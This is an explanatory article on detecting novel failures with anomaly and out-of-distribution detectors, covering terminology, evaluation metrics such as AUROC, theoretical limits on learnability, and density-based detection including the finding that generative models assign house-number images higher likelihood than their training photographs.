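# Detecting new kinds of failure with detectors trained only on known categories

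## The detection problem and how detectors are scored

Anomaly detection means flagging inputs that differ from ordinary ones, such as a faulty part on a production line, an object that a driving system has no category for, or an unfamiliar pattern in network traffic. Engineers build a detector by fitting a statistical model to examples, but the examples never cover everything that can go wrong. A detector's value therefore depends largely on how well it handles kinds of failure missing from its training examples.

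A factory that makes metal nuts might train an inspection system on many photographs of sound nuts and a few of nuts that are bent, scratched or stained. If a nut then arrives flipped over, it may have none of these defects, so nothing in the training data marks it as defective. The system will catch it only if its model of sound nuts is narrow enough to exclude flipped ones, or if the features that distinguish the known defects from sound nuts also happen to distinguish flipped nuts.

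The four defects are real ones that *UniADC* (2025) lists for the metal nuts in MVTec AD, a public collection of factory photographs widely used to test detectors. *Neural-Collapse-guided Task-Free Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that the whole collection has 73 types of defect across 15 kinds of product and material. For the factory above, the flipped nut is a *novel failure*, meaning that its kind appears nowhere in the training data. The bent nut is a *known failure*. Engineers who have too few real defects may also create a *synthetic failure* by pasting a drawn scratch into a photograph of a sound nut.

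### What the detector learns from

Some detectors train on normal data alone. The MVTec AD training set for metal nuts has 220 photographs, all of defect-free nuts, so a detector trained on it can only model what those nuts look like and flag departures from that.

Other detectors start from several labelled normal classes, usually with a neural-network classifier. This is a long chain of simple numerical operations with adjustable weights, which are tuned during training until the correct class receives the highest output. Unlike unlabelled photographs, the labels show which differences matter, but they cover only the known classes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for dogs and cats that receives a picture of a fox. One of its two outputs will be higher, and nothing in its training penalised it for confidently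 labelling a fox "dog".

The nut factory, by contrast, has normal data plus some known or synthetic failures. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test for this situation in *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection*, using three-dimensional scans of washers, pins, screws and nuts from real production lines. The parts have five types of defect (convex, concave, scratch, scar and deformation). The detector is trained on some of these types and then has to tell sound parts from parts with the remaining types. On average, the defects take up only 1.2% of the points in a scan.

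Results from this last situation can depend on whether the training defects come from all kinds of defect or only one. *Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one detector both ways, each time with ten example defects. On AITEX, a set of fabric photographs, the detector scored 0.992 when the ten came from all kinds of defect, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.816 when all ten came from a single kind and it was tested on unseen kinds. Only the lower score is good evidence of how well the detector finds new kinds of failure. The drop is not universal, though. On metal nuts, the same detector still scored 0.983 with one kind of defect in training.

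### Names for the task and kinds of novelty

Several research fields work on versions of this problem under different names. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) sorts them roughly as follows.

| Field | Normal data | What it should flag | Must it also classify normal inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | One group, with a norm fixed in advance | Any departure from the norm, in content or appearance | No |
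| Novelty detection | One class or several | Classes absent from training | No |
| Open-set recognition | Several labelled classes | Classes absent from training | Yes |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection | Usually several labelled classes | Usually classes absent from training | Usually |
| Outlier detection | The majority of a given collection | Items unlike the rest of that collection | No |

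Researchers use these terms more loosely than the table suggests. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) reserves "anomaly detection" for uncleaned training data that may already contain a few anomalies, but notes that researchers use the terms interchangeably.

A distribution specifies how probable each possible input is, and its *support* is the region of input space that examples can be drawn from. An *in-distribution* input, or normal input, comes from the same distribution as the normal training data, while an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from any other distribution.

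Distributions can differ in two ways. *Semantic shift* is a change in what the input is, as with the fox. *Covariate shift* is a change in appearance or recording conditions that doesn't affect the correct label. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a dog in a raincoat, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. If X is the input and Y is its label, covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). Engineers usually want a classifier to cope with covariate shift and to decline to answer under semantic shift.

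Yang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in P(Y), while Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y|X). Taken literally, the first definition would include a change in the ratio of dogs to cats, which a detector should not flag. The relevant change for detection is the appearance of a label that had zero probability in training. Whether a shift is semantic or covariate also depends on the choice of labels. Yang and colleagues classify industrial inspection as covariate shift because a scratched nut is still a nut, but if the labels are "sound" and "defective", the scratch changes the label.

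Researchers also distinguish *near* OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, from *far* OOD inputs, which plainly differ from it, though there is no agreed measure for separating the two. A common choice of training data is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Researchers then treat CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other things, as near OOD and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as far OOD.

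### Unusual inputs and failures

People who use a detector of unusual inputs usually want it to detect failures. But a model can handle an unusual input correctly or fail on an ordinary one, as Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022).

An input can be new but harmless. In one experiment, brightening the CIFAR-10 photographs step by step lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The images already differ from the training data after the first step, but a detector that rejected them all would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. In some applications, new inputs are even welcome. Yang and colleagues note that novelty detection usually treats them as material for further learning.

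A classifier can also fail on normal inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that flags every OOD input and no normal ones, and measured the share of the classifier's errors it caught. Across 18 tests with new classes, the median share was below 93%. The detector missed the rest because they were errors on normal images.

Even that figure makes the detector look too good, because each test mixed the normal images with a whole data set of novel ones. Suppose instead that only 100 images in 100,000 are novel and that the classifier gets 6.3% of the normal ones wrong, as it did on the unaltered photographs. It then makes about 6,300 errors on normal images, and a perfect novelty detector catches only 100 of roughly 6,400 errors in total. A more accurate classifier makes fewer errors on normal images, but the detector still catches none of them.

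Such errors can arise in different ways, as Hodge and colleagues illustrate with a car built for the European market. The car might encounter a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside the conditions its makers planned for. It might encounter a European sign so rare that only a handful of training images contain it. Or it might misread an ordinary sign that the model failed to learn because of how its engineers set up the training. It is reasonable to expect an OOD detector to flag the Chinese sign, doubtful for the rare sign, and unreasonable for the ordinary one.

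A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that an input is new. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that many popular detectors substitute a classifier's uncertainty, or an input's distance from the training data, for a measure of novelty. For example, a classifier trained to recognize dogs can be uncertain about a blurred photo of a dog, even though the photo belongs to a known category.

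### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Salehi and colleagues trace the field back to a 1969 definition of an outlier as an observation that appears to "deviate markedly" from the rest of its sample. The definition doesn't specify what to measure or how large a deviation must be to count as marked, so anyone building a modern detector has to decide both.

A detector gives each input an *anomaly score*, a single number that is higher for more unusual inputs. (Some papers use the opposite sign.) The score can come from a *probability density*, a function that describes how concentrated a distribution is around each point. Inputs where the density is low get high scores. The score can also come from distances between *feature vectors*, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to summarize each input's content. The choice between pixels and features matters because two photographs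 can be close in pixel values but far apart in features, or the reverse.

The detector flags every input that scores above a *threshold*. The *false alarm rate* is the share of normal inputs that it flags, and the *miss rate* is the share of novel inputs that it fails to flag. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate. An operator can set the false alarm rate in advance using normal data held out from training, but the miss rate depends on failures that no one has collected yet, and theorems limit what anyone can guarantee about it.

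Most papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of novel inputs caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random normal one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every novel input above every normal one gets 1. The fabric detector's scores of 0.992 and 0.816 are AUROCs.

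AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no one would use, so papers often also report the *miss rate at 5% false alarms*. Detectors with the same AUROC can have very different miss rates. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) simulated three detectors that all had an AUROC of 0.847 but missed 46%, 54% and 80% of the novel inputs at 5% false alarms.

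Real detectors behave this way too. The same paper tested ODIN, an older method that computes its score from a classifier's outputs, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. Its AUROC of 0.899 on images of house numbers looks good, but at a 5% false alarm rate it missed 50.9% of them. At a 19.6% false alarm rate, it still missed 17.0%. By comparison, it missed only 4.3% of images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects, at the 5% rate. House numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so images that seem very different to a person can still be hard for a detector to catch.

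The miss rate at 5% false alarms is usually abbreviated FPR@95, but some papers use the same abbreviation for a different measure, and the two are not comparable. Most OOD papers count *normal* inputs as the positive class. A true positive rate of 95% then means that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs, and a false positive is a novel input that it also accepts. Other papers count *novel* inputs as positive, which makes FPR@95 the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of novel inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in use, and some papers that did not state theirs.

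### When failures are rare

None of these measures says how often a flag is right. That depends on how common novel inputs are.

Suppose 100,000 inputs pass through a detector and 100 of them are novel. With a miss rate of 20%, the detector catches 80. A false alarm rate of 5% on the other 99,900 inputs produces 4,995 false alarms. The operator has 5,075 flags to check, and 80 of them, about 1.6%, are right. At one minute per check, this takes about 85 hours.

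In general, if a share p of the inputs is novel, the miss rate is m and the false alarm rate is a, then

share of flags that are right = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a].

When p is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Catching all 100 novel inputs instead of 80 would raise that share only to about 2%. If the detector still caught 80, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08% for half of the flags to be correct. That is about sixty times lower than the 5% rate at which papers usually report results.

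Benchmarks hide this because defective items make up much of their test data. The metal-nut test set in MVTec AD has 115 photographs, 93 of which show defective nuts, according to *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026). If the detector from the example had the same two error rates on that mix, more than 98% of its flags would be correct.

The AUROC does not reflect the difference, because it compares one novel input with one normal input at a time, regardless of how many there are of each. For this reason, *Neural-Collapse-guided Task-Free Continual Anomaly Detection* also reports average precision, which averages the share of correct flags over the range of thresholds. But average precision depends on the proportion of defects in the test set, so a set that is four-fifths defects gives a higher score than a production line where defects are rare. Estimating how many flags will be correct on a real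 production line requires recalculating precision with that line's defect rate.

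## What can be proved about inputs absent from training

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no anomaly score lets a detector catch most novel inputs of every possible kind while flagging few normal ones, even if the builder knows the distribution of normal inputs exactly.

### Every score has blind spots

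Proposition 1 of the paper covers every rule that computes an anomaly score from a single input and sometimes gives different inputs the same score. For any such rule, there is a distribution Q, different from the distribution of normal inputs, whose inputs have the same distribution of scores as normal inputs. The detector therefore flags the same share of both at every threshold. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it catches 5% of the inputs from Q, and its AUROC for separating them from normal inputs is 0.5. Practical detectors nearly always give some different inputs the same score, because they reduce thousands of pixel values to one number.

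A small example shows how to construct Q. Suppose there are four possible inputs, and the detector gives less probable inputs a higher score.

| Input | Probability under P | Anomaly score | Probability under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | Low | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | Low | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | High | 0.2 |
| D | 0.2 | High | 0.2 |

Q never produces B and produces A twice as often as P does. A and B have the same score, so under both P and Q, 60% of inputs get the low score and 40% get the high one. A threshold between the two scores flags 40% of normal inputs and 40% of inputs from Q.

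A and B form a *level set* of P, a set of inputs that all have the same probability or density. Moving probability within a level set changes the distribution but not how often each score occurs. The general proof does the same for any score, by making some of the inputs that share a score less probable and the rest more probable while keeping their total probability the same.

Zhang and colleagues also give a continuous example. Let P be a standard two-dimensional normal distribution, whose density p depends only on distance from the origin. Moving each point drawn from P to a diagonal line through the origin, without changing its distance from the origin, turns a round cloud into a line but leaves p(x) the same. A detector that uses −log p(x) as its score therefore cannot distinguish the new points from the original ones. Scores based on "typical sets", which measure how far log p(x) lies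 from its average, fail in the same way.

A score that flags points unusually close to the diagonal would catch these points. But it would miss a shift along the diagonal, which doesn't change the points' distance from it. Collecting more inputs doesn't help if the detector keeps only their scores, because the scores have the same distribution with or without the shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the result to several distributions that a single score can't distinguish from normal data or from each other.

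The Q in the general proof produces only inputs that P can also produce, which makes the result less damaging than it may seem. In the nut factory, Q might be a day when all the nuts happen to lie at the same angle. The distribution has changed, but no nut is defective. For novel failures, the more relevant question is what happens when Q produces inputs that P rarely or never produces.

### When normal and novel inputs overlap

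Perfect detection is impossible when some inputs can come from either the normal or the novel distribution (Zhang and colleagues, Proposition 2), even if both distributions are known exactly. For example, suppose the input is a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 1 for normal inputs and between 0.9 and 1.9 for novel ones. A detector that accepts everything up to 1 misses 10% of novel inputs, while one that accepts only numbers up to 0.9 wrongly flags 10% of normal inputs. For any cutoff in between, the two error rates add up to 10%.

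Real inspection systems can have this problem when their sensors don't record the defect. A nut with a crack on its underside may look exactly like an undamaged one in a photograph taken from above.

Strictly speaking, the proposition holds only if the shared inputs have positive probability under both distributions. The diagonal line in the earlier example lies inside the support of the normal distribution, but a normal point has zero probability of landing on it. A rule that flagged only points on that line would therefore make no errors.

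If the supports don't overlap, exact knowledge of P is enough for perfect detection, because novel inputs have zero density under P and normal inputs have positive density. Zhang and colleagues think common test pairs have non-overlapping supports, since no one would expect to find a house number among CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, however many images they sampled. They acknowledge that this assumption can't be tested.

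### Learning from normal examples alone

Real detectors learn from a finite set of examples. Learning theory studies whether more examples reliably lead to a better rule. For ordinary classification, the answer depends on the *VC dimension* of the available rules, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. Rules that accept an interval on a line have a VC dimension of 2. They can accept or reject two points in any combination, but they cannot accept the outer two of three points and reject the middle one. If the VC dimension is finite, enough labelled examples will yield a nearly optimal rule, whatever distribution the data come from.

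Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether something similar holds for detection, where the training data contain no novel inputs. They use two definitions of success:

- Detection is *learnable under risk* if, as the number of examples grows, an algorithm's expected error rate approaches the best that the available rules allow. If a share α of inputs is novel, the error rate is (1 − α) times the false alarm rate plus α times the miss rate. With several known classes, errors in classifying normal inputs count too.
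- Detection is *learnable under AUC* if the same holds for the AUROC, which depends on neither α nor a threshold.

In both cases, a single guaranteed rate of improvement has to hold for every pair of normal and novel distributions considered. The 2022 conference paper mainly covered risk, and the 2024 journal version added the AUC results.

Unlike ordinary classification, detection cannot be learnable for all distributions. Suppose that normal inputs are equally often *a* and *b*, and that every novel input is *a* in one world and *b* in another. Ranking *a* as more novel than *b* gives an AUROC of 0.75 in the first world and 0.25 in the second, and the opposite ranking reverses the two scores. The training data are the same in both worlds, so no algorithm can do better than 0.5 in both, even though each allows 0.75. Fang and colleagues proved that this kind of failure occurs whenever the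 available rules include two that rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders.

Overlap causes a similar problem for risk. In the example with numbers from 0 to 1.9, the best rule for the shared range, 0.9 to 1, depends on α. The detector should accept inputs in that range if fewer than half of all inputs are novel, and flag them if more than half are. Normal training data contain no information about α, so the algorithm cannot determine which rule to use.

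Fang and colleagues showed that detection is often not learnable even when the supports are disjoint. If the set of rules has a finite VC dimension, there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept, and each input is flagged by at least one rule, then detection is not learnable under risk across all disjoint pairs. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension.

In a fully connected network, each unit passes its output to every unit in the next layer. Some architecture of this kind makes detection learnable on all disjoint pairs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If it is finite, suitably larger networks work too. The same condition applies when performance is measured by AUC.

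An algorithm can memorize normal inputs if the number of possible inputs is finite. When the normal and novel distributions can be any disjoint pair, any input absent from training could be novel, so the safe rule is to accept only inputs that appeared in training. With a finite number of possible inputs, the training set will eventually include nearly all normal inputs.

Digital images satisfy this condition, but that doesn't help much. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255, so there are about 10^7398 possible images. Memorization would be impractical even with far fewer. If a camera produced a million equally likely normal images, a detector that had memorized a million random examples would still flag about 37% of new normal inputs. Reducing this to 5% would take about three million examples.

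### Why disjoint supports are not enough

Fang and colleagues' negative result for disjoint supports depends on limiting the set of rules. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) allows every possible rule and also relaxes the definition of success. *Uniform* learnability requires a number of examples, fixed in advance, that is enough for every pair of distributions. *Non-uniform* learnability lets the algorithm keep drawing examples until it meets its own stopping condition, so harder distributions can take longer. Detection on all disjoint pairs is not learnable even in this weaker sense.

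The proof runs roughly as follows. Suppose normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a trained detector accepts 95% of that range on average. Then it must accept some point *y* in at least 95% of training runs. Now suppose instead that the normal distribution excludes a tiny interval around *y*, and that every novel input is exactly *y*. The supports are disjoint, as required. But if the interval is small enough, excluding it almost never changes the training examples, so the detector still accepts *y* in about 95% of runs. Its false alarm rate is about 5% and its miss rate about 95%, the same as flagging 5% of inputs at random.

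Accepting more or less of the range only trades one kind of error for the other. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that for every algorithm there is a disjoint pair on which its expected error rate is at least α(1 − α). This bound is 25% when half of the inputs are novel, even though a perfect rule exists for that pair.

The example also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if the rules are simple enough for ordinary classification and always include one that is nearly optimal for both normal and novel inputs. In Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample, each rule accepts every point in the range except one. These rules have a VC dimension of only 1, and one labelled novel example would reveal the excluded point, but no number of normal examples does.

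Theorists who study learning from positive examples alone have long known of this difficulty. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) describes a classical result that such learning works only if the VC dimension stays bounded when rules are combined by intersection. Intervals meet this condition because the intersection of two intervals is another interval. Rules that each exclude one point do not, since intersecting them can exclude any finite set of points. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) uses much the same kind of rule in a different setting, Leslie Valiant's original model of learning, to show that a VC dimension of 1 is not enough for learning there.

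Garov and Chaudhuri then looked for additional assumptions that would make detection learnable. The table gives their results for inputs with two or more dimensions.

| Assumption about the data | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum size |
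| Disjoint supports, and the normal or novel density changes gradually | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| Disjoint supports and a convex normal region | No | No |
| Disjoint supports, a convex normal region and a normal distribution with a density | Yes | No, even if the region has a known maximum size |

If the density of novel inputs is zero at every normal point and changes only gradually, few novel inputs can lie very close to normal ones, which has much the same effect as a gap between them. The required condition, Hölder continuity, limits how much the density can change over a given distance, and the algorithm must be given that limit.

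A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the normal region is convex, a detector can safely accept everything inside the convex hull of its training examples, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. But a detector that accepts only the hull may still reject most new normal inputs. If the normal region is a disc and nearly all normal inputs lie exactly on its rim, the convex hull of any finite set of examples will include almost none of the rim. Requiring the normal distribution to have a density excludes this case, because the rim has zero area and would therefore have zero probability.

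The convex hull is one instance of a general procedure that accepts an input only if no pair of distributions consistent with the training data would make it novel. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) uses a similar set called the closure, the largest set contained in every rule that fits the positive examples.

### A guarantee when there is a gap

If novel inputs always lie more than τ away from the normal region, the detector can be simple. It accepts any input within τ of a training example and flags everything else.

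For instance, suppose normal inputs lie between 0 and 10, τ is 1, and the training examples are 2, 3.5 and 7. The detector accepts numbers from 1 to 4.5 and from 6 to 8. A normal input of 5.5 triggers a false alarm. Novel inputs must be below −1 or above 11, so the detector catches all of them.

The miss rate is zero however few examples there are. Only the false alarm rate needs to fall, and the builder can measure it on fresh normal inputs. Detection is non-uniformly learnable here because the algorithm can add examples until that rate is low enough.

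Fixing the number of examples in advance requires a limit on the size of the normal region. Without one, normal inputs could form any number of separate clusters, so for any fixed number of examples, some distribution would have too many clusters to sample.

With such a limit, Garov and Chaudhuri calculate how many examples are enough. They divide the region into M small cells, each with a diagonal of at most τ, so that a single training example anywhere in a cell makes the detector accept the whole cell. Suppose that the goal is a false alarm rate of at most ε. Cells that each hold less than ε/M of the normal probability hold less than ε in total, so they can stay empty. Any other cell has a probability of at most e^(−εN/M) of remaining empty after N examples. Adding this up over all the cells, the probability of missing the goal is at most M·e^(−εN/M). To make this no larger than δ, it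 is enough to have

N = (M/ε) · ln(M/δ).

This takes many examples because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 10 cells along each axis, there are 100 cells in two dimensions, 1,000 in three and 10^20 in 20. For a 95% chance that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, the formula gives about 15,000 examples in two dimensions and about 10^23 in 20.

These numbers are larger than necessary, because a ball of radius τ around an example also covers neighbouring cells. Comparing volumes gives a minimum. Suppose normal inputs are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, and τ is 0.14. In two dimensions the cube is a square, and a disc of radius 0.14 covers about 6% of it, so the detector needs at least 16 examples to accept 95% of normal inputs. In 20 dimensions, a ball of the same radius covers about 2 × 10^−19 of the cube, so the detector needs more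 than 4 × 10^18 examples.

Statisticians studied this construction long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019) traces the method, which estimates a region using balls around data points, to Devroye and Wise in 1980. Under certain conditions on the region's shape, the distance between the estimated and true regions shrinks in proportion to (log n / n)^(1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. Ignoring the logarithm, halving that distance takes 4 times as many examples in two dimensions and about a million times as many in 20. *Adaptation to lowest density regions with application to support recovery* (2014) shows that even the best rate that any method can guarantee, under assumptions about how smooth the density is, slows as the dimension grows.

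Real data usually require fewer examples, because they occupy only a small part of the input space. Photographs of undamaged metal nuts vary in angle, lighting and surface texture, but most combinations of pixel values look nothing like a nut. If normal inputs occupied only 1,000 of the 10^20 cells, the same calculation would give about 200,000 examples. That is a feasible number, though still far more than the 220 training photographs of metal nuts in MVTec AD.

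### Detectors for a stated family of failures

These theorems rule out a detector that works for every kind of novel input, but not one that works for a specified family, such as all inputs more than τ away from the normal region.

The strongest guarantee is possible when the family of possible novel distributions is very narrow. If the builder knows both the normal density p and the novel density q, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no anomaly score catches more inputs drawn from q than the ratio q(x)/p(x) does at the same false alarm rate. But this ratio may do badly on other novel inputs, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing scores is useful only after researchers have agreed on the family.

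Fang and colleagues prove a result for broader families that have finitely many possible normal distributions and a bounded input space. Detection is then learnable under risk if and only if, for each normal distribution, a single rule is nearly optimal for the normal inputs and for every novel distribution that might accompany them. A factory with one product and one camera arguably meets the assumptions about normal distributions and input space, but whether such a rule exists depends on which failures its engineers include in the family. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different algorithms because no single one will work everywhere.

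Normal data cannot confirm that future failures will belong to the family covered by such a guarantee. The gap τ, for example, depends on defects that no one has seen, and it can be small compared with ordinary variation. If a photograph of a nut has 10,000 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1, a scratch that changes 100 pixels by 0.5 moves the photograph a distance of √(100 × 0.5²) = 5. Brighter lighting that changes every pixel by 0.1 moves it by √(10,000 × 0.1²) = 10. The photograph of the scratched nut is therefore closer to the original than a photograph of the unscratched nut under brighter light. If the detector has only the original photograph for comparison, it cannot accept the brighter one without also accepting the scratched one. With τ set below 5, it needs training photographs at closely spaced levels of brightness.

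Feature vectors can reduce this problem. A network might compute features that hardly change with the lighting but change a lot with a scratch, which widens the gap relative to normal variation. But the network might also discard differences that matter. If it gave a flipped nut the same feature vector as an upright one, the two would overlap in feature space even though their photographs differ, and by Proposition 2 no score computed from those features could separate them perfectly.

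The theory is more pessimistic than detectors' benchmark results. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that benchmark data may have helpful properties, such as a clear gap between normal and novel inputs, at least in the features of a well-trained network. Consistent with this, Fang and colleagues proved that a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds when there is a gap, provided the input space is compact and the normal classes are themselves learnable. They describe it as an open question whether near OOD detection, where normal and novel inputs may overlap, is feasible.

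Garov and Chaudhuri's other explanation is that the theorems concern the worst case. In the proofs, an adversary chooses the distributions after seeing how the algorithm works, for example by placing all novel inputs at a point that the detector tends to accept. Researchers don't choose benchmark images, such as photos of house numbers, this way. An analysis of average cases might give better guarantees, but it would also require an assumption about unseen failures, because it would have to specify which novel distributions are likely. Garov and Chaudhuri say that their own results still generally fall short of explaining why detectors succeed in practice.

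They also propose studying detectors that receive a whole batch of unlabelled inputs after deployment, which could reveal, for instance, how common novel inputs are. However, *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that unlabelled data cannot expose novel inputs whose scores are distributed like those of the highest-scoring normal inputs.

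## Detection by probability density

If normal and novel inputs never overlap, exact knowledge of the normal density p is enough for perfect detection. Engineers never have that knowledge, but they can estimate p from normal data. Density-based detection has three steps:

1. Fit a density model p_θ to the normal training data, usually by adjusting its parameters θ to make the average of log p_θ(x) over the training examples as high as possible.
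2. Give each new input x the anomaly score −log p_θ(x).
3. Set the threshold using normal inputs held out from training, for example at the score that 5% of them exceed, and flag everything above it.

Suppose the diameters of sound washers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20 mm and a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. The score is then a constant plus z²/2, where z is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Since 5% of sound washers have a z beyond ±1.96, the detector flags diameters below about 19.8 mm or above about 20.2 mm. It would flag a 20.3 mm washer whatever had gone wrong, which makes the method attractive for detecting novel failures.

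### Models that supply a density

A washer's diameter is one number, while a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. Researchers have used several kinds of model to estimate densities.

| Model | How it assigns a density | Is the density exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Describes the data as one bell-shaped cloud with a mean and a covariance matrix, or as a mixture of several clouds | Yes |
| Kernel density estimate | Puts a small bump on each training example and averages the bumps | Yes |
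| Autoregressive model | Predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones and multiplies the predicted probabilities | Yes |
| Normalizing flow | Converts the input, by reversible steps, into a point from a simple distribution | Yes |
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | Averages over all the values of hidden variables that could have produced the input | No, only a bound or an estimate |
| Diffusion model | Learns to remove noise from inputs, and uses its error to approximate a bound on the density | Usually not |

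An autoregressive model uses the rule that any joint probability is a product of conditional ones: p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. A normalizing flow uses an invertible function f to turn x into z = f(x), where z has a known density p_Z, typically a standard normal one. Its log density is

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The second term corrects for stretching. If f doubles all distances near x in one dimension, the density at x is twice the density at f(x).

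"Exact" here refers to the density of the fitted model. The calculation can be exact even if the model describes the data badly.

### When low density is the best score

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for detecting novel inputs with a known density q is the ratio q(x)/p(x). Flagging a small region around x adds false alarms in proportion to p(x) and catches novel inputs in proportion to q(x). Flagging the regions with the highest ratio first therefore catches the most novel inputs for a given false-alarm rate.

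Let p be the density of known inputs and q the density of novel ones. The logarithm of the ratio q(x)/p(x) is log q(x) − log p(x). If q is constant, ranking inputs by this ratio is the same as ranking them by −log p(x), so low density is the best possible score when novel inputs are spread uniformly over the input space. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) traces this choice of a constant q to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop.

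They also derive the ratio from Bayes' rule. If a share α of inputs is novel, the probability that x is novel is

1 / [1 + (1 − α)p(x) / (αq(x))].

The probability that an input x is novel rises with q(x)/p(x), where q is the density of novel inputs and p is the density of normal ones, so ranking inputs by either quantity gives the same order. If one input in 1,000 is novel, q(x) has to be about 1,000 times p(x) before x is more likely to be novel than normal.

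A uniform q is a strange assumption for photographs. An image drawn uniformly from all possible images has an independent random colour at every pixel, so it looks like coloured static. Scoring photographs by the probability density of their pixels is therefore the best way to detect static, but a scratched nut doesn't look like static.

The density rule can also be optimal for other distributions of novel inputs, as long as q(x)/p(x) rises whenever p(x) falls. This happens, for example, if both distributions are normal with the same mean and the novel one is wider. If the novel one is narrower, the ratio falls as p(x) falls, and the best score ranks inputs in the opposite order from the density rule.

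### House numbers that look more normal than normal photographs

Before 2018, many researchers expected deep generative models to give unfamiliar images a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) using Glow, a normalizing flow. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, then computed the density it gave to CIFAR-10 test images and to SVHN images of house numbers.

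Bits per dimension is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means that the model assigns the image a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, and house numbers averaged 2.389. The difference of 1.075 bits in each of 3,072 dimensions adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, so the typical density of a house number was about 10^994 times that of a CIFAR-10 test image.

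The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few odd images did not cause the reversal. A second Glow, trained on pictures of clothing, averaged 2.958 bits per dimension on new pictures of clothing and 1.833 on handwritten digits. An autoregressive model and a VAE showed the same reversal on both pairs of data sets.

With CIFAR-10 as normal data and SVHN as novel data, plain likelihood is a much worse detector than guessing. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reports an AUROC of 0.095, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

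Flagging high densities instead of low ones wouldn't work in general, although it would turn 0.095 into 0.905 in this case. The reversal disappeared when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers and tested it on CIFAR-10 images. It also depends on which images are novel. In *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) trained an autoregressive model on CIFAR-10. It gave 3.12 bits per dimension to normal images, 2.13 to house numbers and 3.33 to photographs of celebrities' faces. A detector that flagged high densities would catch the house numbers but tend to accept the faces.

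Later work found similar behaviour outside images. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) reports that likelihood-based scores can have exceptionally low AUROCs on text far from the training domain. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still calls likelihood scoring a central approach, while *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes the likelihoods of deep generative models as an unreliable indicator.

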